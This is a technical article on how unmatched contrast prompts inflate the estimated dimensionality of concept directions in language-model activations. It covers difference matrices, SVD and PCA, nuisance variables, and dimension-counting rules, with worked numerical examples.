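# How Unmatched Contrast Prompts Inflate the Estimated Dimensionality of a Concept

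## Contrast pairs and the question of how many directions a concept has

A contrast pair is two prompts, or two prompt-and-response texts, meant to differ only in whether some concept is present. To study how a language model represents the concept, researchers run both texts through the model, record its activations at the same point in each run, and subtract one set from the other. The difference should reflect the concept. With many pairs, they can also count the independent directions the differences span, and they often treat this count as the concept's dimensionality. The count tends to be too high when the paired texts also differ in length, topic, template or wording.

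### Activations and differences

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is several thousand in most current models. This list, called an activation, is a vector, or a point in a space with $d$ axes, so one can add, subtract and average activations. In this section, $h(x)$ denotes the activation that text $x$ produces at one fixed layer and token position. The layer and position have to stay fixed because the same text gives quite different vectors at different layers and tokens.

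Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question in their data on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The positive member of the pair is the question followed by "(A)", the negative member the same question followed by "(B)". Subtracting the activations at the answer letter gives the difference vector of pair $i$:

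$$\delta_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$$

Whatever the two texts contribute equally to the activation cancels here. A single pair is still a poor guide, since, in the words of *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a "two-item contrast rarely lands on a single axis". The usual remedy is to average over $N$ pairs:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

The difference of means is the standard estimate of a single concept direction. Adding it to a model's activations while the model writes is called steering. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

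One direction can have a large effect, but averaging the differences between contrast pairs can't show how many directions a concept has. The average of $N$ vectors is always one vector, so the method returns a single line whether the concept occupies one direction of activation space or fifty. It doesn't need pairs, either. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts that express a concept and 50 that lack or oppose it, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Because the groups are the same size, pairing the texts and averaging the differences would give the same result however they were paired.

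Re-pairing the same texts changes every difference vector $\delta_i$ but leaves their mean $\bar\delta$ the same. The question of dimensionality arises only when someone keeps the difference vectors separate and looks at how they spread, and the choice of pairs then matters a great deal.

### Decomposing the difference matrix

Stack the difference vectors as rows and the result is the difference matrix $D$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as

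$$D = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. The first is the direction along which the rows of $D$ have the largest total squared length, and each later column maximizes the same quantity among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length along the $j$th direction. The squared entries in column $j$ of $U$ give each pair's share of that total. The spectrum is the list of values $\sigma_j^2/N$. These add up to the average squared length of a difference vector, so each value is the portion that one direction accounts for.

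Suppose three contrast pairs in a three-dimensional space have difference vectors $(2,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,-1,0)$. Their average is $(2,0,0)$, which doesn't show the variation along the second axis. The spectrum does show it. Its values are $4$, $2/3$ and $0$, which correspond to a strong direction along the first axis, a weak one along the second, and no component along the third.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the close relative that most papers name. It finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, which are, as the survey *Representation Learning* (2012) puts it, the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. For difference vectors the directions $v_j$ and their variances $\lambda_j$ satisfy

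$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\delta_i-\bar\delta)(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^\top v_j = \lambda_j v_j$$

PCA differs from the SVD above only in that it subtracts the mean first. In the small example, this removes the strong direction, which was the mean, and leaves only the $2/3$. Software does not always make clear which version it uses. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, offers PCA on the difference vectors and on activations measured from each pair's midpoint. The midpoint version amounts to an SVD of the uncentred difference matrix, because the two members of each pair sit at plus and minus half of $\delta_i$.

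Neither decomposition determines how many directions a concept has. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix, which cannot exceed the smaller of $N$ and $d$. With real activations the rank usually reaches that limit, so forty pairs give forty directions, most with tiny singular values. The researcher therefore has to choose a cutoff. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) keeps enough directions to cover 98% of the total, which gives a concept subspace of between 61 and 74 dimensions, depending on the amount of data and the number of examples in the prompt. According to the paper, the absolute number depends on the estimator and the threshold.

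### History: from word pairs to prompts

The contrast-pair method is older than large language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied it to word embeddings learned from Google News articles, in which each word has one fixed vector of 300 numbers. They took ten pairs, such as *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one vector from the other within each pair. The ten differences pointed in different directions instead of giving a single gender vector. The paper gives three reasons, which still apply to prompts: different pairs carry different associations, some words have additional senses (as in *to grandfather a regulation* or *man the station*), and a finite body of text leaves noise in every vector.

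The team scaled the ten differences to equal length and computed their principal components. The first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, repeated this a thousand times, and found that the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. They hypothesized that the top component captures gender, and they left the number of dimensions as a parameter $k$ for the user to set.

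This baseline was easy to beat. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each component accounts for roughly a tenth of the total variance, and the top component of almost any ten word pairs with something in common would exceed that. The result is good evidence that the gender pairs share a direction. It doesn't show whether gender is all they share, or whether the other nine components are noise or also represent gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that Schmidt, working independently, had made the opposite choice and removed one dimension for every gender pair.

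*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applied a similar method to language models. It attached opposite answers to the same question, took the top principal component of the differences in activations, and used it to sort true from false. The paper calls this "similar in spirit" to the work on gender. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. They place each stimulus in a template for asking how much of a concept the stimulus contains, and by default they record the activation at the last token. They group the stimuli in pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them, subtract the activations within each pair, scale each difference to a common length, and run PCA. The first principal component is the "reading vector".

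The pairs in this recipe can be random, with the concept sometimes stronger in one member and sometimes in the other. When the researchers do have a fixed positive and negative side, they flip the sign of every second difference, which keeps the mean near zero so that centring does not subtract the direction they are looking for. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing answers by the reading vector gave an average accuracy of 57 to 61 per cent across three sizes of Llama 2, depending on the stimuli, against 32 per cent for standard scoring. A difference of means can only give one direction. Zou and colleagues had the rest of the spectrum available but kept only the first component.

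### Why the number matters

Three uses of a concept direction depend on it. To monitor a concept, Zou and colleagues take the dot product of an activation with the reading vector $v$, and anything the model encodes at right angles to $v$ contributes nothing to the score. To steer, they add or subtract $v$. To erase, they project it out:

$$h' = h - \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Projecting out $v$ removes only the component along $v$. If the concept occupies a plane, one of the plane's two dimensions remains after the edit. Overestimating the number of directions is also harmful, because projecting out each extra direction removes whatever else the model stores there.

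*SLAM* (2026) watermarks text by steering sentence structure, using the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In models of about two billion parameters, one feature was enough for many structural concepts. In nine-billion-parameter models, the same concept was spread over 5 to 15 weak features. Using only one of them lost most of the signal, so the method had to take several directions from an SVD of the difference matrix.

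However, an estimate can have the right number of dimensions but the wrong directions. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) estimated where the language model BERT encodes gender in short biographies, using logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. A classifier could read gender from either method's subspace as well as from the full activation. It could still recover gender to a considerable degree after the logistic regression subspace was removed, but could recover almost nothing after the LEACE subspace was removed. Because the data has only two gender labels, neither subspace can have more than two dimensions, so the difference must come from which directions each method found.

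The number of directions also determines whether people describe a concept as a line or as a subspace with an internal structure worth mapping. Researchers disagree about which description fits refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests.

### Everything that differs within a pair

All of this assumes that the difference matrix reflects only the concept. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes the members of a pair as vectors that "(ideally) differ only in the dimension under study". The word "ideally" matters because SVD and PCA decompose every difference that remains after subtraction, whether or not it relates to the concept.

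Real contrast pairs differ in much more than the target concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went" as an example pair for formality. These prompts also differ in medium, recipient and nearly every word. Closer matching helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares translations of the same mathematics problem, which keeps the content about as constant as possible. But it calls the result "language-associated variation" rather than pure language, because a translation also changes the tokens, the wording and possibly the way the model represents the mathematics.

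Subtraction also doesn't necessarily make the activations simpler. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested 21 combinations of a model and a target, and in all 21 the paired differences spread over more directions than the activations on texts that show the target. This may be partly arithmetic. If subtraction cancels a few large directions that both members of a pair share, the many small ones make up a larger portion of what remains.

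An unintended feature can even determine the first principal component. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) formed pairs by labelling each film review "positive" in one member and "negative" in the other, then randomly chose either "Banana" or "Shed" to append to both. PCA on the differences sorted the reviews by the appended word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Because both members of a pair had the same word, any fixed contribution from it should largely have cancelled. The word must have changed how the model responded to the labels, and that change remained in the differences.

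The slang question from the beginning has the same weakness, although its two texts differ by a single token. Panickssery and colleagues report that their activations always separate by letter, A or B, independently of the behaviour. Suppose the corrigible answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half. The letter then pushes half of the difference vectors one way and half the opposite way. These effects cancel in the difference of means but not in the SVD, because squared lengths add up regardless of sign. A researcher who counts directions in the spectrum therefore finds two, one for corrigibility and one for the letter.

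## How unmatched prompts put extra directions into the difference matrix

If the corrigible answer were always A in questions like the one about slang, the letter would shift all the difference vectors in the same direction. The researcher would then find one direction instead of two, but it would partly represent the letter. The same holds for length, topic and wording, and a short model shows why.

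### An additive model of the difference vector

Suppose the two texts in a pair can differ in $K$ ways besides the concept. For pair $i$, the list $z_i$ holds these $K$ nuisance differences as numbers. Its first entry might be the number of tokens by which the positive text is longer. Its second might be $+1$ if the positive text has the letter A and $-1$ if it has the letter B. The model is

$$\delta_i = s_i u + B z_i + e_i$$

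The unit vector $u$ is the concept direction, and $s_i$ is how much the concept changes in pair $i$. The matrix $B$ has one column for each nuisance difference, and column $k$ is the shift in activation that one unit of difference $k$ produces. The noise $e_i$ is everything else, including any difference that has no column in $B$.

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same model for texts that differ in several unlabelled respects. Their example is a pair of product descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptive adjective, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. They assume that each attribute shifts the activation along its own fixed vector, so the difference is a weighted sum of the vectors for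 the attributes that changed. They don't single out any attribute as the target, so colour has the same standing as prettiness. Likewise, in the model above, $u$ differs from the columns of $B$ only in that the researcher is interested in it.

To see what an SVD makes of such vectors, multiply each one by its own transpose and average over the pairs. Since $D = U\Sigma V^\top$, this average equals $V(\Sigma^\top\Sigma/N)V^\top$. Its eigenvectors are therefore the directions that the SVD finds, and its eigenvalues are the spectrum. With bars for averages over pairs, the model gives

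$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\delta_i^\top = \overline{s^2}\,uu^\top + \left(u\,\overline{sz}^\top B^\top + B\,\overline{sz}\,u^\top\right) + B\,\overline{zz^\top}B^\top + R$$

The first term is the concept's own contribution and has a single direction. The bracket comes from nuisance differences that accompany the concept on average. It can rotate the directions that the SVD finds, but it adds no directions beyond those in the other terms. The third term contributes up to $K$ directions. Because it averages products, gaps of $+10$ tokens in one pair and $-10$ in the next do not cancel. $R$ contains everything that involves noise. If the noise is unrelated to $s_i$ and $z_i$, its cross terms shrink towards zero as the number of pairs grows, leaving only its own covariance. Noise alone is enough to give a real difference matrix full rank, so the statements about rank below apply only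 to the other terms.

### Constant and varying nuisance differences

Assume for the moment that the concept changes by the same amount $s$ in every pair. The average of the nuisance products splits into a part due to the average difference and a part due to the spread around it, $\overline{zz^\top} = \bar z\bar z^\top + C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the nuisance differences. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

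$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\delta_i^\top = (su + B\bar z)(su + B\bar z)^\top + B\,C\,B^\top + R$$

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for the activations of a class of texts. The scatter of a class around a common centre is the covariance within the class plus the outer product of its average displacement from that centre with itself.

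If the nuisance differences are the same in every pair, $C$ is zero and only the first product remains. That product is a vector multiplied by its own transpose, which has rank one, so a constant nuisance difference changes the direction from $u$ to $u + B\bar z/s$ without raising the rank. If the nuisance differences vary, $C$ is not zero, and the total rank is one plus the rank of $BCB^\top$, or just the rank of $BCB^\top$ if the average difference vector already lies in its column space.

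Suppose a concept has strength 2 along the first axis and each extra token in the positive text shifts the activation by 0.1 along the second. Three pairs are enough to show the cases.

| Extra tokens in the positive text | Difference vectors | Average | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| −10, 0, 10 | (2, −1), (2, 0), (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0, 10, 20 | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 |

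When the gap is always ten tokens, the average difference tilts about 27 degrees away from the concept, but the differences still span only one direction. When the gaps vary but average to zero, the average difference matches the concept direction exactly, but the differences span two directions. These are the difference vectors from the three-pair example in the previous section, which left the second axis undefined. The last row has both faults, as do most real prompt sets, because a varying gap rarely averages to zero. Balancing the data is a sensible precaution when estimating a steering vector, but it doesn't help with counting directions.

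The result for constant differences depends on equal strengths. If $s_i$ varies while the nuisance difference stays at a fixed vector $b$, the difference vectors $s_i u + b$ lie on a line that does not pass through the origin, so they span a plane. With strengths of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and a ten-token gap throughout, the uncentred matrix has rank two, although the second direction accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the total. Subtracting the mean removes $b$ and leaves $(s_i - \bar s)u$, so centred PCA recovers the untilted concept direction from the variation in its strength.

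Even an exact count would not settle which directions belong to the concept. For any list of $K$ numbers $a$,

$$su + Bz_i = s(u + Ba) + B(z_i - sa)$$

The same difference vectors fit a concept direction of $u + Ba$ as well as they fit $u$, if every nuisance difference is shifted by the same amount. Measuring $z_i$ would rule out the shift, but the activations alone cannot. To exclude this kind of ambiguity, Joshi and colleagues assume that, for each attribute, every other attribute changes in at least some pairs where the first stays fixed. Otherwise two attributes might always change together, and no method could separate them. A set of contrast pairs violates this condition by design, because the target concept changes in every pair. To satisfy it, the researcher would have to add placebo pairs, whose members have the same concept label but differ in nuisance features. The condition is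 sufficient for their proof but not strictly necessary, though an ordinary contrast set contains nothing that could replace it.

### Interaction

So far, each difference has had a fixed effect. If that were always true, identical topics and templates within each pair would make $z_i$ zero and remove every extra direction. But the concept's own difference vector may depend on the context. Let $c$ be the strength of the concept in a text, and let $t$ be a list of numbers that describes the topic. Suppose

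$$h(x) = h_0 + cu + Tt + cGt$$

The matrix $T$ gives the effect of the topic by itself, and $G$ gives the change in the concept's direction from topic to topic. Two texts on the same topic have the same $t$. Subtracting one from the other, with $s = c^+ - c^-$, leaves

$$\delta = s(u + Gt)$$

Both texts in a pair share a topic, so the topic's own effect $Tt$ cancels, but the interaction $Gt$ remains because only one text has the concept at full strength. When the topic changes from pair to pair, this interaction spreads the difference vectors into new directions. With $m$ topics, they can span up to $m$ dimensions in total.

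*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses prompts that are about as well matched as prompts can be. A language model supplied 100 subjects for each concept, and each subject appears in two short sentences that differ only at the end, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy". For chaos, the subjects include a street, a hospital and a party, each described as peaceful and then as chaotic. Chaos in a hospital is an emergency, but at a party it may be a sign of success, so a model could well represent the two changes differently. The paper averages over subjects, which leaves $u$ plus the average interaction and discards each subject's deviation from that average, whereas an SVD of the same pairs would keep those deviations.

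In the previous section's film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed", interaction outweighed the intended concept. Joshi and colleagues' model cannot represent such interactions because it gives each attribute the same vector in every context.

A researcher can't tell an interaction from a varying nuisance difference from the spectrum alone. Length gaps of $-10$, $0$ and $10$ tokens produce the difference vectors $(2,-1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Three pairs of matched length on three topics produce the same vectors if the concept points in a slightly different direction for each topic. The second direction is a fault in the prompts if it comes from length, but it may be a fact about the concept if it comes from topic, depending on how the researcher defines the concept.

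### Length, topic, template and tokens

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. These differences affect the activation in different ways, and some are more likely to be constant than others.

Prompt length affects the activation because the last token of a longer prompt sits at a later position and draws on more earlier tokens. The length gap between the two sides of a pair is constant when the concept itself needs the extra words. In the cross-modal sentences about depth, "a flower is far away" always has one more word than "a flower is nearby". The gap varies when people or language models write the two sides freely. Wang and colleagues build their prompts from lists of clue words and discard any pair whose lists differ by more than two tokens, because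 a classifier could otherwise exploit list length. Gaps of up to two tokens in either direction remain. The additive model also treats the effect of length as linear. If the first five extra tokens shift the activation in one direction and the next five shift it in another, length alone adds more than one direction.

A text's content words convey its topic and affect the activation at every later token. When one text is about topic $a$ and the other about topic $b$, the difference vector contains the topic vector of $a$ minus that of $b$. Differences among $m$ topics span at most $m-1$ dimensions, so ten topics can add up to nine directions. Topic tends to vary between texts that were not originally pairs. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), when no matched counterpart is available, a common heuristic is to subtract the average activation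 over the whole dataset from the average over the texts that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is more common in mathematics than elsewhere, the result includes some of the mathematics topic vector. Pairing those texts at random to count directions would also put a topic difference in nearly every pair. Xenos and colleagues note that contrastive pairing cancels shared features but can leave systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or response length. They tested the effect on steering by skewing their examples towards one topic.

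A template is the fixed wording around the part of the prompt that changes. Its effect cancels when both prompts in a pair have the same template, apart from any interaction with the concept. When a researcher puts one instruction before all the positive texts and another before all the negative ones, the template difference is constant and merges with the concept difference. A set with only one such pair of instructions can therefore yield a low dimension count and a direction that mostly reflects the template. With several such pairs of instructions, the template difference varies across the set.

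Differences between tokens matter most at the position where the researcher records the activation. The activation at a token starts out as a vector for that token, and each layer adds to it, so the token's identity tends to persist. A different word early in the prompt affects the final position only through attention, whereas a different final word changes the activation there directly. This is why a single letter was enough to separate the activations in Panickssery and colleagues' questions. The cross-modal sentences end in the word that carries the concept, so the difference between their activations at that word reflects the English words "happy" and "sad" as well as the two emotions. The word difference is the same in all 100 pairs, so it doesn't raise the rank of the difference matrix, but averaging doesn't remove it either.

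Recording the activation one token earlier, before the answer letter, does not solve the problem. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used situations from NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Both prompts in a pair listed the same options, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and stopped before the answer. The two texts therefore contained the same letters, but the model was about to write a different one in each case. The team computed the difference of means, then held it fixed while changing which letter stood for which judgement.

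When the answer letters were reassigned, steering mostly favoured the old letter, whereas it should have followed the judgement to its new letter if the vector represented the judgement. Under the original assignment, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the source answer by 4.63, averaged over four models of seven to nine billion parameters. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still favoured the old target letter by 3.00, while the effect on the intended judgement was $-0.33$. Over all five reassignments, the effect on the old letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the effect on the judgement from $-0.97$ to 2.18. In the additive model, the difference in letters was a constant nuisance difference, because each judgement always had the same letter when the team built the vector.

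The result doesn't hold for every dataset. Steering favoured the old letters overall on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, although one of the four models showed the opposite. On Social Chemistry 101, which contains judgements of everyday actions, it favoured the meaning. Gao and colleagues intervened in middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and about three quarters of the way through the network for the other two datasets. On NormBank, they found that the letter effect appears mainly in later layers, so depth may explain part of the disagreement. When the situation comes before the options, the activation at the end of the situation can't depend on the letters, because these models process text from left to right.

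### A formality pair in detail

All four kinds of difference can occur in one short pair, such as the formality pair that the previous section quoted.

| | "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance." | "Text a friend about how the quarter went." |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | email | text message |
| Recipient | not stated | a friend |
| Subject | business results | how the quarter went, perhaps in private life |
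| Opening verb | draft | text |
| Register named outright | yes, "professional" | no |
| Grammar | a participle, "summarizing" | a clause with "about how" |
| Number of words | 7 | 8 |
| Likely reply | several paragraphs | a sentence or two |
| Last word | performance | went |

The pair contrasts a request for formal writing with a request for informal writing. Both prompts are themselves plain instructions, neither markedly formal nor markedly informal.

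*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses 50 pairs per trait and records activations at the last token. As printed, both prompts end in a full stop. If the full stop is the last token, both activations are recorded at the same token, and "performance" and "went" affect them only through attention. This is an advantage over the answer-letter design, but it does not affect the other rows of the table.

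Whether each row tilts the mean or adds a direction depends on the other 49 pairs. If they all contrast a professional document with a message to a friend, much of the difference in recipient and medium is the same in every pair. If another pair contrasts a legal letter with a forum post, the particular media, the subject and the wording all change. The paper's sentiment pair shows that closer matching was possible within the same format. One prompt asks for an enthusiastic review of a product "you loved" and the other for a negative review of a product "you disliked". Both are nine words long and have the same grammar.

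The paper also compares the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. For formality, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.14 in Qwen2.5 3B (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The largest variation in the activations therefore had little to do with the average difference between formal and informal requests. Varying topics and tasks would produce this result, but the evidence is indirect because PCA on activations also picks up topics that both members of a pair share. The paper instead concludes from the comparison that quite different vectors can have similar effects on a model's output.

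### Elaboration and the length of the reply

The two formality prompts are almost equally long, but they call for replies of different lengths. Work on the side effects of steering suggests that reply length matters. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as using analogies, asking for clarification and explaining a policy clearly. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from about 50 prompt pairs, using one shared template and the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then steered three models with the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, between 47 and 52 per model, and had another language model score the replies on all 67 behaviours.

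One pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the table of effects in all three models. Many vectors made the replies either terser or more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09 points on a four-point scale and lowered the punchy copywriting score by 0.89.

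A judge that gave longer replies higher marks could produce such a pattern, so Ong and colleagues checked for this. In replies without steering, the leading pattern in the scores explained only 8.6 to 10 per cent of the variance. When they removed the part of each score that response length predicts, the dominant pattern's share of the variance rose from 56–65 per cent to 71–76 per cent. But the vectors' contributions to the pattern correlated strongly with their effects on response length, at 0.93 to 0.94. The steering vectors seem to change how much the model elaborates, with extra length as a consequence. The link with length is less clear in a smaller set of 26 behaviours in Gemma 3 12B, where the second pattern was more strongly related to length than the first.

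These figures describe judged behaviour, so they can't be used to count directions in activation space. They are consistent with a constant nuisance difference in the original pairs. A prompt that calls for analogies or worked examples will usually call for a fuller reply than its counterpart, and the difference of means then includes a component for elaboration. But elaboration may also be part of what it means to give examples or explain a policy. Ong and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, because their pairs don't vary the fullness of the reply while keeping the behaviour fixed.

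For counting directions, $z_i$ should therefore include the expected length of the reply as well as the length of the prompt. A formality set might include the email and the text message, whose expected replies differ greatly in length, and a pair of prompts asking for a formal and a casual one-line greeting, whose expected replies hardly differ. The difference in elaboration would then vary from pair to pair and add its own direction, even if the two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens.

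## How each way of counting dimensions responds to nuisance variation

The counting rule determines how much an extra direction, such as elaboration, adds to the apparent rank. All the common rules start from the spectrum, but some depend mainly on its large values and others on its small ones. A stronger nuisance direction can even lower the count.

A small example makes the rules comparable. Suppose the difference vectors span seven perpendicular directions. The concept contributes 9 to their average squared length, prompt length contributes 4, and five topic directions contribute 1 each:

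$$\lambda = (9,\;4,\;1,\;1,\;1,\;1,\;1)$$

The total is 18. The concept has a single direction by construction, so any count above one is too high.

### Variance thresholds and elbows

A variance threshold keeps the smallest number of directions whose values add up to a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$k_\tau = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j \ge \tau\sum_j \lambda_j\Big\}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the target is 16.2. The first five values add up to 16 and the first six to 17, so the count is 6. A threshold of 50 per cent gives 1, 75 per cent gives 3, 80 per cent gives 4 and 95 per cent gives 7. A researcher can get any whole number from 1 to 7 from this spectrum by changing the threshold.

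The elbow rule is to plot the values in descending order and keep those before the curve flattens. Here the curve flattens after the second value, so the count is 2, one for the concept and one for length. Cutting at the largest drop, from 9 to 4, would give a count of 1. If a little noise added 0.01 to every direction, cutting at the largest ratio between consecutive values would give 7, because the values fall from 1.01 to 0.01 after the seventh. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, calls the rule subjective and open to bias from the user's judgement.

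Real spectra often have no elbow. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics from 15 language models and embedded each one. The spectra declined smoothly for every topic. The first two components explained 25 to 41 per cent of the variance, and reaching 90 per cent took 60 to 110 components. These are embeddings of single texts, not difference vectors, but for either kind of vector a smooth decline leaves the elbow rule without a clear cutoff and makes the threshold rule include components far into the tail.

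### Participation ratio and entropy

The participation ratio has no threshold to choose:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2} = \frac{18^2}{81+16+5} \approx 3.18$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ when $D$ values are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count, because one tiny extra value raises the rank by a full unit but barely changes the participation ratio. They also mention a rule of thumb that the participation ratio is roughly the number of leading directions needed to explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In the example, the first three directions explain 78 per cent.

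Entropy-based effective rank turns the spectrum into shares, $p_j = \lambda_j/\sum_i\lambda_i$, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big) \approx 4.41$$

It also equals $D$ when $D$ values are equal, but it is never lower than the participation ratio because it gives small values more weight. The same formula applied to the singular values without squaring them gives 6.26 for this example. A reported "effective rank" therefore means little unless the paper gives the formula.

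Spectra with different shapes can give the same dimension count. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about the effective number of different metaphors, which they compute with the same entropy formula. An effective number near two may come from two equally common metaphors, or from one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Likewise, a participation ratio of about two could mean that a concept has two equal directions, or one strong direction and dozens of weak nuisance directions.

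Effective rank and participation ratio also ignore the total amount of variation. Metaphors about time were among the most alike in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, yet time ranked as the most or second most diverse of the twelve topics on both measures. Most of the responses compared time to a river, and the small variation that remained was spread across many directions. Contrast pairs can show the same effect. If the concept's contribution falls from 9 to 1 while those of length and topic stay the same, the participation ratio rises from 3.18 to 4.55. Pairs that barely express the concept will therefore tend to give it more dimensions than pairs that express it strongly.

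### Strong nuisance directions and weak tails

The table shows two changes to the example. One strengthens a few nuisance directions, and the other adds a faint tail of independent noise with the same small variance in each of 4,096 coordinates, the width of many models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Spectrum | 90% rule | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
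| Concept 9, length 4, five topics at 1 | 6 | 3.18 | 4.41 |
| Length raised from 4 to 40 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| Three nuisance directions at 9 in place of length | 5 | 5.11 | 5.96 |
| First example plus noise of 0.001 per coordinate | 1,887 | 4.78 | 25.2 |
| First example plus noise of 0.01 per coordinate | 3,507 | 33.8 | 934 |

When several nuisance directions are about as strong as the concept, each adds roughly one to the participation ratio and the entropy rank. A single nuisance direction much stronger than the rest lowers every count, because the concept and the topics become a small share of the total variation. A low count is therefore not evidence that the pairs are well matched. With length at 40, for example, the 90 per cent rule returns 2, which looks much more reasonable than 6, although the pairs are much worse matched.

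The tail affects the threshold rule most. Noise with a variance of 0.01 per coordinate is a hundred times weaker than any topic direction, but over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to 41, more than twice the variance from everything else combined. The rule therefore counts 3,500 noise directions before it reaches its target. The participation ratio is much less sensitive to the weaker tail, but even it increases tenfold when the noise variance is 0.01.

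These figures describe the population spectrum, which the average approaches as the number of pairs grows without limit. The spectrum from a sample of $N$ pairs has at most $N$ non-zero values. For Gaussian noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the 90 per cent rule gives about 375 dimensions with 500 pairs and about 690 with 1,000, so the count mainly reflects how many pairs the researcher collected.

The participation ratio also increases with sample size, but it levels off sooner. Chun and colleagues show that for centred data in which all vectors have similar lengths, the estimate from $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units follows approximately

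$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The term in $Q$ matters in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons. In a language model, every coordinate can be read, so only the number of inputs matters. With 100 pairs, a true value of 33.8 would be estimated at about 25. Chun and colleagues tested this on the 4,096-dimensional activations of a Llama 3 model, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low, although it still showed how dimensionality rose and fell across the layers. Their corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the sample size changed.

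The correction makes the estimate independent of sample size, but it can't remove nuisance variation. Chun and colleagues also correct for noise by comparing two recordings of the same stimuli, which is useful for brains because the noise changes from one recording to the next. A language model computes essentially the same activation each time it reads the same text, so a second run would reproduce whatever is particular to each prompt pair, and the correction would treat it as signal.

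### Centring

The spectrum in the example is uncentred. Suppose the concept has the same strength in every pair, while the length and topic differences average to zero. Centring the data for PCA then removes the concept along with the mean, and the spectrum becomes $(4,1,1,1,1,1)$, with a total of 9 and a 90 per cent target of 8.1. The first five values add up to 8, so the count is again 6, even though none of the six directions is the concept.

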